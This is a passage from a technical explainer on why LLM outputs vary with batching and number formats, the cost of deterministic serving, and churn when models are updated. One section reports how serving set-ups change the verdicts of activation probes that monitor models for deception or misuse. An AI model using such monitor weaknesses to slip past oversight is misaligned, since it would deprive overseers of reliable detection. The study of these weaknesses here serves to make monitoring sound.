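Real differences are much smaller, but they pass through every layer and reach the scores of the candidate tokens. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where this changed the text. In one set-up, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

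Each new token depends on the text the model has already generated, so one changed token can affect everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server receiving six requests per second. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch of matching tokens. The comparison is position by position, so one extra word makes the rest count as different even if the meaning is the same.

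The output can also depend on how the server divides up a single request. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) gives the example of a 150-token text. If all 150 tokens arrive as a prompt, the kernels group them differently than if 100 arrive as a prompt and the model generates the other 50. Servers also save their work on the beginning of a conversation and reuse it, so the grouping can depend on what the server has saved.

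Batches don't explain every case. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) repeated one request on an NVIDIA H100 with nothing else in the batch and still got different texts. The variation stopped when they switched off an attention routine from NVIDIA's cuDNN library. In one run, a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, and a competing token overtook it. That drop of 0.125 is the smallest step that BF16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent for numbers of that size.

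Repeated runs under the same conditions seem to differ only rarely. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs gave identical results when the inputs, hardware, software, number format and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. The exceptions involved kernels that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, and few modern serving programs still use such kernels.

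### How many answers change

Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, with each model always choosing the top-scoring token. Changing the load altered Qwen3-30B's text on 790 problems (60%) and its final answer on 33 (2.5%). It altered Llama-3.1-70B's text on 484 problems (37%) and its final answer on 16 (1.2%). Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points for either model, so, as with retrained networks, average accuracy didn't reveal the changes in individual answers.

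Different wording often doesn't matter to a human reader, but software may act on it. Qi and colleagues tested a model on 188 requests that each required a function call, which is an instruction to another program. Changing the batch altered two of the calls. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that might check an account in one run and pass the customer to a human in another. An agent's behavior also varies because databases and web pages change between runs, which fixing the random seed can't prevent.

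Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of the number format. They ran four models on 12 set-ups, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. AIME has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems.

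| Format | Binary digits after the leading one | Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME (points) | Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 (points) | Average standard deviation of answer length, MATH500 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 9.15 | 1.04 | 2,774 |
| FP16 | 10 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 2,090 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0 | 0.12 | 139 |

In BF16, over 90% of the MATH500 answers differed somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. FP32 still rounds, but its steps are about 65,000 times finer than BF16's, so rounding rarely changes which of two tokens ranks higher.

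The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME is large partly because the test has only 30 problems, so one answer is worth 3.3 points. Independent coin flips on every problem would give a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points, so the measured figure is about as high as chance could make it. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point. But many researchers report a single run on AIME, where a lucky set-up could be mistaken for a better model.

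Models that answer without long reasoning varied less. On AIME in BF16, the standard deviation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 1.71 points. Long reasoning gives rounding more chances to change a token. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens were often very close in probability in the reasoning models.

FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time, just before each multiplication. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

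### Which probabilities move

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities. They ran the same questions 50 times alongside different requests, using four models with 8 to 12 billion weights and four types of chip, one of them from Huawei. They stopped each comparison once any run produced a different token, so the probabilities they compared always followed the same text.

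For about 90% of the candidate tokens they recorded, the probability varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs. Nearly all the larger movements were in probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens and a temperature of 1, it is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

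If rounding raises s₁ by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, but a probability of 99% becomes only 99.1%. Rounding is therefore unlikely to change the next word when that word has a high probability. Fu and colleagues suggest that an engineer could estimate how sensitive a reply is from the probabilities in a single run. At temperatures above zero, rounding also slightly changes the odds of each random draw.

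The results were similar across models and chips, and across versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion weights. All the tests used BF16 and exam questions in English. Each test ran on a single chip, so variation may be greater in large services that spread a model over many GPUs.

It isn't clear whether outputs vary more in large or small batches. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, and Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. But Fu and colleagues changed the other requests in a batch of fixed size, while Yuan and colleagues compared different numbers of GPUs.

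### Monitors that read a model's activations

Some companies monitor a language model with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations (the numbers passing between its layers) to detect signs of problems such as deception or misuse. Engineers train a probe with one batch size and number format, but the server may use others. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three language models to recognise spam or positive film reviews, then tested how often a probe's classification changed between set-ups.

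| What the probe read | All cases | Cases with matching text | Cases with different text |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding had little direct effect on the probes, whose verdicts changed mainly because the model had generated different text. In BF16, a different batch size changed the first generated token in 2.1% of cases and the 20th in 25%. In FP32, changing the batch size changed no tokens and none of the 201,960 verdicts.

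The texts diverged much sooner in Khatri's test than in the test by Gond and colleagues, where hundreds of tokens usually matched. A likely reason is that Khatri gave the models bare sentences, which can plausibly continue in many ways.

At the 20th token, the average change in a probe's accuracy was only 0.31 percentage points, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed. Errors occurred in both directions, so a monitor would gain about as many false alarms as it lost detections. But spam and film reviews are easy to classify, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they handle harder cases and use stricter thresholds.

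### Making the arithmetic ignore the batch

To achieve batch invariance, Thinking Machines fixed the order of addition in the three operations that sum over long lists in a typical language model.

Normalisation keeps the numbers within a layer at a similar scale:

normalised x = x / √(average of x²) × weight

If there are fewer requests than processors, an ordinary kernel splits the sum needed for each average among several processors to keep them all busy. The batch-invariant kernel gives each request to one processor and leaves the others idle. This adds little time, because a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

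Matrix multiplication accounts for much of the computation. Kernels cut the result into tiles and give each tile to a processor. A small batch yields few tiles, so an ordinary kernel may split the sums or use different chip instructions, either of which changes the order of addition. A batch-invariant kernel uses one configuration for every batch size. In the Thinking Machines test, it was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

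Attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, is the hardest to change. Its sums grow with the length of the text, so long conversations would be very slow if the kernel didn't split the sums into parts. Ordinary kernels choose the number of parts according to how many processors are free, so they might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four parts of 250, or into a different number when the server is busier. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the parts instead. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always form three parts of 256 and one of 232. Its kernel also stores new tokens next to the old ones before it starts adding, so the boundaries between parts don't depend on how the tokens arrived.

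With these changes, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

### The cost in speed

Thinking Machines timed 1,000 short replies from a model with 8 billion weights. The standard server took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports a smaller average slowdown of 34% after LMSYS engineers adapted the kernels for SGLang, a widely used serving program.

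The slowdown can be much larger on other workloads. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels reduced a server's token output by up to 74%. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server produced 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When just one needed a repeatable answer, all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

Several newer systems keep most of the fast kernels and control the conditions in which they run:

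- CoRun processes each prompt alone, then fills every decode batch up to a fixed size with dummy requests.
- BlockLock gives a protected request the same position and the same amount of space in every batch, so its neighbours can change without affecting it.
- LLM-42 generates text quickly, then recomputes it in blocks of fixed size. If a token differs, the system discards the text from that point and continues from the recomputed version. Only requests that ask for repeatability go through the check.
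- Detent keeps many fast kernels but stops the server from choosing among them according to the current batch. Engineers make the choice in advance, based on the expected traffic.

| System | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | 62% more time |
| SGLang | 34% more time on average |
| CoRun | 68% more time for one decode step, against 356% with batch-invariant kernels |
| BlockLock | 0.5 to 0.8% more time than ordinary batching in PyTorch |
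| LLM-42 | 2% fewer tokens per second when one request in 11 needs repeatability |
| Detent | 4 to 17% more time per token |

The figures come from different models, chips and workloads, and each team measured its own system. Xin and colleagues also tested LLM-42 and found it 15 to 20% slower than Detent, even when only 2% of requests needed repeatable answers. Detent depends on a good traffic forecast. One model took 4.17 times as long on long documents with settings meant for short chats as with the right settings.

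Deterministic serving has moved beyond research. The *Batch Invariance* page in the documentation of vLLM, another popular serving program, lists support for chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels for training and serving, and calls their overhead in decoding negligible.

One reason to use exact arithmetic is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Serving software usually generates the answers, and separate training software recomputes their probabilities. If the two programs round differently, training updates the model using slightly wrong probabilities.

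Xin and colleagues used a training recipe known to be unstable. With standard software, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 between steps 299 and 500. When the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model used identical arithmetic, the reward rose to 0.843. Thinking Machines also saw training collapse with mismatched software and succeed with matched software. A statistical correction for the mismatch also worked in that experiment, so exact repeatability is not the only remedy.

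### Should a language model be deterministic?

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that determinism is the wrong goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, and a test that records one reply per prompt misses the rest. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to some prompt 1% of the time at the temperature customers use. A single test at temperature zero will probably miss it, while 300 replies sampled at that temperature have a 95% chance of including it. The paper reports that single-reply tests underestimated both what models could do and how often they failed.

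A model's output can be reproducible in three senses. The strictest is bitwise determinism, where every run gives exactly the same output. Two looser goals are distributional reproducibility, where the possible replies keep the same frequencies, and semantic stability, where the wording may change but the meaning does not. For most users, stable meaning arguably matters far more than identical text.

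This is a strong argument for sampling many replies in a test. It is a weak argument against batch invariance, because engineers can choose repeatability and variety separately. LMSYS combines them by letting each request carry its own seed. The software uses the seed to compute a number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for every candidate token i, and picks the token with the highest value of

sᵢ / T − ln(−ln uᵢ)

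where sᵢ is the token's score and T the temperature. Over many seeds, this selects each token with the probability that the temperature formula gives it. The same seed always selects the same token, provided the scores are the same, and batch-invariant kernels ensure that they are. A tester can use 300 seeds to get 300 varied replies, and if one is dangerous, rerun that seed to study it.

Rounding errors are also a poor source of variety. The responses about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens, and the variation that rounding errors do cause depends on traffic at that moment.

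Gond and colleagues would let customers choose for each request whether the output must be repeatable, since audits and software tests need repeatable answers and creative writing usually doesn't. In practice, one request can still affect another's reply. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded replies changed when another request in the batch used a different sampling method, such as always taking the top token, but not when every request used ordinary temperature sampling. A team that relies on seeds should therefore test them with the mix of requests it expects.

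Joshi and colleagues also object that once an attacker finds a prompt that makes a deterministic model misbehave, that prompt works every time. A service can reduce this risk by choosing the seeds itself and keeping them secret, but at temperature zero the seed has no effect.

### Repeatable but wrong

Batch invariance does not make a model more accurate. Across standard serving, SGLang's deterministic mode and Detent, Qwen3-30B scored between 93.5% and 94.2% on the school mathematics problems, and Llama-3.1-70B scored between 94.6% and 94.9%. Fixing the order of addition makes the model choose consistently between two nearly tied tokens, but the token it chooses is no more likely to be right.

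A repeatable mistake can even be harder to notice than one that varies. Someone who doubts an answer may ask again, and conflicting replies would warn them. A deterministic server at temperature zero repeats the same wrong answer, which the user may take as confirmation.

CoRun's guarantee covers changes in the other requests, but not a change of chip, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that major updates to a kernel library shifted a model's internal values by 1 to 5%. A company that moves a deterministic model to new hardware may therefore get different answers, even though the new answers are also repeatable. To reproduce an old answer, it needs the original software and type of chip as well as the weights, the prompt and the seed.

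## What happens when a deployed model is replaced

Even a company whose servers produce repeatable outputs will eventually replace its model. Engineers collect more training data, add new inputs and improve the training method, then want to launch the new model. They also make some updates only to save money, such as storing the weights in fewer bits, and Watson-Daniels and colleagues note that these updates can change individual predictions too.

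### A better average with new mistakes

An early study of the problem, by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate* (2016), considers an old model with 90% accuracy and a new one with 91%. If each question has two possible answers, every changed answer is either a new success or a new mistake. The gain in accuracy is the difference between the two, and churn is their sum, so

churn = gain in accuracy + 2 × (negative flip rate)

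At best, the new model keeps all the old model's right answers and corrects 1% of cases, so churn is 1%. At worst, all of the new model's errors (9% of cases) are on questions the old model got right, and it corrects all of the old model's errors (10% of cases), so churn is 19%.

Replacing a model often introduces many new mistakes, even when accuracy improves. Yan and colleagues compared AlexNet, an early image network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 and found that the upgrade changed the answer from right to wrong on 3% of all test images. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) replaced a BERT language model with a larger version in a test of recognising whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points, but the negative flip rate was 2.82%. For every thousand question pairs, the larger model corrected about 32 answers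 and introduced about 28 new errors.

High churn also makes it harder to tell whether a new model is better. A team can test this by running both models on many unlabelled cases and paying people to check a sample of those where the answers differ. In the best case above, every difference is an improvement, and Cormier and colleagues calculate that 10 checks are enough for statistical significance. In the worst case, only 10 in 19 differences are improvements, and the team needs almost 1,000 checks. Cormier and colleagues also tried nine ordinary updates, combining three datasets with three learning methods. 100 checks would have had a better than even chance of confirming an improvement in only two of the nine, although in two of the others the new model was no more accurate than the old one.

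### Users who have learned when to trust a model

Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps relying on the model for those patients.

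Bansal and colleagues tested whether this can outweigh a gain in accuracy by paying people to play a game. In each of 150 rounds, an assistant called Marvin classified an object as defective or not. A player who accepted its answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead compute the correct answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting earned 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents a round on average. To make money, players had to learn when it was wrong, for example on blue squares. A player who knew this perfectly could average 3.2 cents a round.

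Halfway through the game, an update raised the accuracy of Marvin, the players' assistant, to 85%. For some players the update only removed errors, so Marvin still failed on small blue squares but no longer on large ones. For others it also introduced errors on new kinds of object. The first group did better than players whose assistant never changed. The second group did worse than those players, despite having a more accurate assistant, because they had to relearn its weaknesses.

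Marvin's errors followed a simple rule that players could see, and rules with fewer conditions and no random exceptions were easier to learn. A real network's mistakes may be too scattered for anyone to learn, in which case users have less trust for an update to destroy. An update is most dangerous when it moves errors into a group that users recognise, such as elderly patients.

### Software built on the old outputs

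Other programs can also depend on how a model behaves. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes a finance department that uses a purchased text-recognition model to read receipts. To catch fraud, the department keeps a list of fake company names, such as "G00gle" with two zeros. The list works only if the model distinguishes a zero from the letter O.

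They simulated an update that trained the text-recognition model on five times as much data, in which a quarter of the labels for certain similar characters were wrong. Its average accuracy on single characters rose from 64% to 77%, but its accuracy on the digit zero fell from 89% to 10%. If one misread character is enough to defeat the list and errors are independent, then

chance of missing a name = 1 − (product of the accuracies for its characters)

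This chance rose from 85% to 99% for "G00gle" and from 55% to 86% for "Nlke", which has a lower-case L in place of the i. Accuracy on the capital Z also fell from 79% to 21%, though none of the wrong labels involved that letter. The noise was artificial and the recogniser weak, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate how common it is.

Srivastava and colleagues propose tracking two numbers at each update. One is the share of the old model's right answers that survive, which Bansal and colleagues also use. The other is the share of the new model's errors that the old model made too:

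error compatibility = (both models wrong) / (new model wrong)

The share of a new model's errors that the old model also made matters because other software may already have ways of handling the old errors, but not the new ones. This share is especially useful for assessing a very accurate model, which can preserve nearly all the old right answers even if every error it makes is new. When Srivastava and colleagues retrained a simple credit-risk model on identical data, the new model preserved 94.5% of the old model's right answers, and 78.3% of the new model's errors were old ones. For the text-recognition update, the figures were 89% and 71%.

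A list of the lost answers can also reveal what went wrong. In a test with film reviews, Srivastava and colleagues mislabelled many of the comedy reviews in the new training data. At some noise levels, accuracy rose for both positive and negative reviews but fell for comedies, so anyone monitoring only the first two categories would have missed the drop. But at one of the highest noise levels, comedies made up 59.5% of the lost answers, compared with 20% when the labels were clean.

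The software that uses a model's score often just compares it with a threshold. Suppose a bank sends every payment with a fraud score above 0.9 to a human reviewer. A new model could rank payments in the same order but give them slightly lower scores. Fewer payments would then reach the reviewer and more fraud would get through, although a test of the ranking would show no change. The bank has to set the threshold again for each version, using payments it already knows to be legitimate or fraudulent.

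Software built around a model doesn't always break when the model is replaced. In *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested stored programs that help a model click on the right part of a screenshot by choosing where to zoom in first. They moved the programs from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5, and from Sonnet 5.5 to Opus 5.5. On one benchmark the programs raised the new models' accuracy by 10 to 18 percentage points, and on another they lowered it by up to 10 points or made no difference. The size of these effects changed with the model, by up to 6.9 points in the final test, but they detected no program that switched from helpful to harmful or the reverse. In three of four settings, the decisions made for the old model about which programs to keep were still the best ones for the new model. Both moves were to a larger model from the same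 company, which is probably an easy case.

### Google's advertising models

*On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of these problems in a live service. It describes the model that predicts clicks on Google's search advertisements, which has billions of weights, trains on more than a hundred billion examples and handles over 100,000 requests per second. An auction uses the model's predictions to decide which advertisements appear and what advertisers pay.

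Suppose someone searches for yarn, and the model predicts a 15.3% chance of a click for one shop and 10.4% for another. If the shops offer $1.00 and $1.40 per click, showing the first is worth an average of 15.3 cents and showing the second 14.6 cents, so the first wins a simple auction. If a second copy of the model predicts 14.0% and 11.4%, the values are 14.0 and 16.0 cents, and the other shop wins. Each prediction differs by about 9% between the two copies. Anil and colleagues report average differences of up to 20% between paired deep models.

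The system can also choose to show no advertisement, so the predicted values need to be accurate as well as correctly ordered. If every prediction drops by a tenth, the ranking stays the same but some advertisements no longer seem worth showing.

Two deployed copies of a model that show different advertisements also collect different training data for their successors. In an example from Anil and colleagues, one model trains on many good advertisements at the top of the page and wrongly attributes the clicks to position. Another first trains on good advertisements lower down and correctly attributes the clicks to relevance. Both make the same predictions for these advertisements. Once deployed, however, the first model will probably show fewer advertisements in low positions, so it will collect less of the evidence that could correct its mistake.

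The usual accuracy test may not reveal any of this. Google's engineers test the model on each new example just before training on it, but these examples come from advertisements that the system selected. Two models can score equally well on them and still produce different auction results.

Anil and colleagues warn that a new model's experimental gains may disappear when engineers retrain it and put it into production. One likely cause is that the experiment tested a single training run, and a retrained copy makes different predictions. Another is that an experimental model learns from data shaped by the deployed model, but after launch it increasingly learns from the results of its own choices. Dozens of engineers may also be working on such a model at once, and the best result from many experiments is likely to be partly due to luck.

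### Which answers will a language-model update break?

Sheng and Lu compared six pairs of older and newer language models, including the two versions of Qwen that gave different answers about the loudest animal. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights and always output the top-scoring token. For five of the pairs, the table shows the percentage of the old model's right answers that the new model got wrong. It leaves out the sixth pair, Llama 2 and Llama 3, where the jump in ability was much larger.

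| Test | Qwen 2.5 → 3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | Qwen 2 → 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 28.3 | 27.4 | 24.7 |
| GPQA (hard science, multiple choice) | 41.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 | 6.1 | 17.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 10.4 | 25.4 |
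| MBPP (programming) | 13.5 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 11.7 | 12.9 |

Average accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the new Mistral model scored 1.8 points higher on MATH but failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved.

A flip can happen without the model having lost an ability. The models scored close to random guessing on GPQA, and someone who guesses right on a question with four options has a 75% chance of guessing wrong the next time. The smallest figures may also include noise from serving. Qwen3 lost 31 right answers on GSM8K. In experiments by Xin and colleagues, changing only the server load altered a larger Qwen3 model's final answer on 33 of 1,319 school problems, though not always for the worse.

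If a company could tell which answers an update would break, it could send those requests to the old model or a human. Sheng and Lu tested two kinds of warning signal. Some use one model's output, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by measuring how much more probability the new model assigns to its answer than the old model assigns to that same answer. They scored each signal by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right, so a signal no better than chance scores 0.5.

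No signal worked best everywhere. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. Comparisons between versions helped most often on programming, where a model can write a faulty program with high confidence, but the results were inconsistent even there. On HumanEval, adding the comparison described above to confidence raised the AUC by 0.215 for Gemma and lowered it by 0.112 for Mistral. These results rest on only 17 and 10 flips, so part of the inconsistency may be chance. Combining several comparison signals rarely beat the best single one.

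All these figures depend on knowing which questions the old model got right. Operators of a live service don't have this information, and without it the AUC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because the new model also has low confidence on many questions that both versions get wrong.

Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model in three test cases. For Qwen on GSM8K, ranking requests by confidence caught 40% of the negative flips, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. For Llama on MBPP, a comparison signal caught 31%, but accuracy didn't improve, because the old model also gave wrong answers to requests that the new one had got right. Only Gemma on HumanEval showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three problems. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, but a company would have to choose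 one in advance and, for the comparison signals, pay to run both models.

### Replacing the search step

Many services look up documents and give them to a language model before it answers. Replacing the retriever, the program that finds the documents, can also make correct answers wrong, even if the language model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced BM25, an older method that matches words, with three neural retrievers. It counted a search as successful if at least one relevant passage appeared among the top results.

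As a baseline, they also made small changes to two settings of BM25, one at a time. The table shows the results when each retriever returned ten passages.

| Collection | BM25 successes | Lost after a small change of settings | Lost with a neural retriever | Newly found by a neural retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 1,600 | 20 to 23 | 63 to 97 | 1,137 to 1,422 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia, several facts per question) | 6,484 | 9 | 125 to 156 | 708 to 747 |
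| FiQA (finance) | 306 | 2 to 4 | 28 to 38 | 117 to 184 |

Replacing BM25 with neural retrievers gained far more successes than it lost, but it lost several times as many as a small adjustment did. For a service that uses only the top passage, the losses were much larger, between 8.6% and 37.5% of BM25's successes. Some of these may not be real losses, because a new retriever can return a useful passage that no one has marked as relevant.

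The share of successes lost also depends on how success is defined. HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one passage. When Irankhah and Arif counted a search as successful only if all the relevant passages were among the top ten, the share lost on HotpotQA rose from about 2% to between 12% and 17%. They also gave the passages from the old and new retrievers to the same language model and found that some of the lost searches led to wrong answers.

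### How much of the churn comes from the update?

Some predictions would change even if the old model were retrained with the same recipe. The same-recipe baseline measures this churn, and any churn beyond it is due to the update. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) treats the difference between two retrained copies of a model as the minimum difference to expect between two versions.

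Xie and colleagues found that, averaged over seven language tasks, retraining BERT with a new seed produced a negative flip rate of 4.31%, and upgrading to the larger BERT produced 4.57%. The 0.26-point difference understates the effect of the upgrade, as the results for one of the tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another, help to show. The old model's accuracy on this task was 83.8%.

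| Replacement | Accuracy | Negative flips | Relative negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same BERT, new seed | 83.6% | 3.56% | 26% |
| RoBERTa | 87.6% | 2.64% | 25% |
| Larger BERT | 86.1% | 3.95% | 34% |
| ELECTRA | 88.9% | 3.50% | 38% |
| ALBERT | 85.3% | 5.22% | 42% |

RoBERTa, a BERT model with improved pre-training, caused fewer negative flips than a new seed did, so subtraction would give its upgrade a negative effect. The reason is that a more accurate model makes fewer errors, and each negative flip is an error. The last column corrects for this with a formula from Yan and colleagues:

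relative negative flip rate = (negative flip rate) / (old accuracy × new error rate)

The denominator is the negative flip rate we would expect if the two models' errors were unrelated. By this measure, switching to RoBERTa was about as disruptive as changing the random seed, and switching to the larger BERT was clearly more disruptive.

Churn can be split more exactly. For a given input, let pₖ be the share of runs of the old recipe that give answer k, and qₖ the share of runs of the new recipe. Two runs agree if they both give the same answer, so

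old baseline = 1 − Σ pₖ²

new baseline = 1 − Σ qₖ²

expected churn = 1 − Σ pₖqₖ

A little algebra turns the last line into

expected churn = (old baseline + new baseline) / 2 + ½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

The first term is the part due to retraining, and the second is the part due to the update. The second term is zero only if the two recipes give each answer equally often. Averaging both terms over all inputs gives the split for the whole service.

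Suppose 60% of the old recipe's runs approve a certain loan, and all of the new recipe's runs do. Two runs of the old recipe then disagree 48% of the time (1 − (0.6² + 0.4²)), which is the old baseline. The new baseline is zero, and the expected churn is 40%. Under the formula, 24 points of that churn come from retraining and 16 from the update. Subtracting only the old baseline would give −8 points for the update, because an old and a new model can disagree less often than two runs of the old recipe if the new recipe is more consistent. Expected churn cannot, however, be lower than the average of the two baselines.

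A team that already has a deployed model and a candidate can make a first estimate of how much of the difference between them comes from the update by training each recipe once more. If the deployed model and the candidate differ on 9% of inputs, while two runs of one recipe differ on 6% and two runs of the other differ on 5%, then about 5.5 points (the average of 6 and 5) come from retraining and the remaining 3.5 from the update.

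The result is approximate because the formula describes an average over many runs, while the company has one deployed model and one candidate, and either may be unusual. In a system like Google's, the deployed model also influences the training data, and retraining on stored data doesn't reproduce that influence. Customers who use a company's language model usually can't retrain it.

The split also doesn't explain why a particular answer changed, but retraining helps predict which answers are at risk. Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained several networks on the old data that performed almost equally well, and noted the cases where their predictions conflicted. They then updated the model. When the update added only the last 5% of the data, 73% of the changed predictions on census data and 85% on credit data were among those cases. When the update doubled the data, the figures fell to 58%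 and 47%.

Training even one extra model can help identify which predictions are likely to flip after retraining. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) compares ranking predictions by disagreement with a single extra model, trained on a random resample of the data, to ranking them by the original model's own uncertainty. Disagreement gave the better ranking of flip risk on all eight chemistry datasets.

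## Measuring the risk by training several copies

Training one extra copy of a model shows that some answers depend on the seed, but not how bad an unlucky run could be or which users it would affect. To estimate that, the architect of a service needs several copies, meaning separate runs of one training recipe. D'Amour and colleagues used such copies to detect underspecification. The same approach can measure the risk to a particular service:

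1. Write down what the service must do and what counts as a failure.
2. List the details that should not matter.
3. Train K copies that differ only in those details.
4. Run every copy on the standard test, on cases from each important user group and on the stress tests.
5. For each test, record the average score, the standard deviation between copies, the worst copy and the disagreement rate for every pair of copies.
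6. Weight the results by how often each kind of request occurs and how much an error costs.

Suppose a clinic wants a network that sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine. Marking an urgent message as routine delays care, while marking a routine message as urgent wastes a nurse's time, so the clinic should count these errors separately. It should also write down its definitions before it sees any results, because with ten copies of the network and dozens of tests, some results will look bad or reassuring by chance.

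### What to vary and what to hold fixed

The random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the way the GPU grouped its sums are all irrelevant to the clinic. The copies should differ in all of these at once, because the next retrained model will too. Summers and Dinneen found that varying one source of randomness often produces nearly the full spread, but there were exceptions. Varying all of them requires no extra training runs.

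The team should choose the seeds in advance and keep every result, because dropping runs after seeing their scores can badly distort the spread it reports. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), David Picard tried up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10. The scores didn't vary much overall, but it was easy to find seeds that did far better or worse than average. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two designs for a game-playing agent, guards against this selection with a plan file, written before the first run, that lists three seeds from a pilot and a fixed rule for generating 27 more. The seeds can be any numbers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares five seeds on standard language tasks and reports that none was best throughout, though some engineers believe that 42 is a lucky seed.

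The test has to stay the same for every copy, because small changes to it can change a score as much as retraining does. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models each question 64 times, then repeated the whole test unchanged. No score changed by more than 1.4 percentage points. But on a set of multiple-choice science questions, changing the order of the options or the position of the right answer changed most scores by more than 5 points.

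Picking tokens at random also makes a language model's scores vary. The team can measure this variation by testing one copy several times. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) does this with sets of competition problems, averaging over 32 answers per problem. Repeated tests of the same model had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.8 points with 83 problems and 0.7 to 1.2 points with 30 problems. Three separately trained copies varied by about 0.3 points, so random token choices could explain all of that variation.

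### Is the spread real?

The clinic trains ten copies and tests each on 300 messages from patients who are writing in a second language. The copies get 12% of these wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Some of this spread is luck, since each copy trips over different borderline messages. For a question with two possible answers, the formula e/(2n) estimates how much:

expected noise = √(0.12 / (2 × 300)) = 1.41 points

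Variances add, so the rest of the spread is

excess = √(2.1² − 1.41²) = 1.55 points

A chi-square test shows whether noise alone could plausibly produce the whole spread:

chi-square = (K − 1) × (observed variance) / (noise variance) = 9 × 4.41 / 2.00 = 19.8

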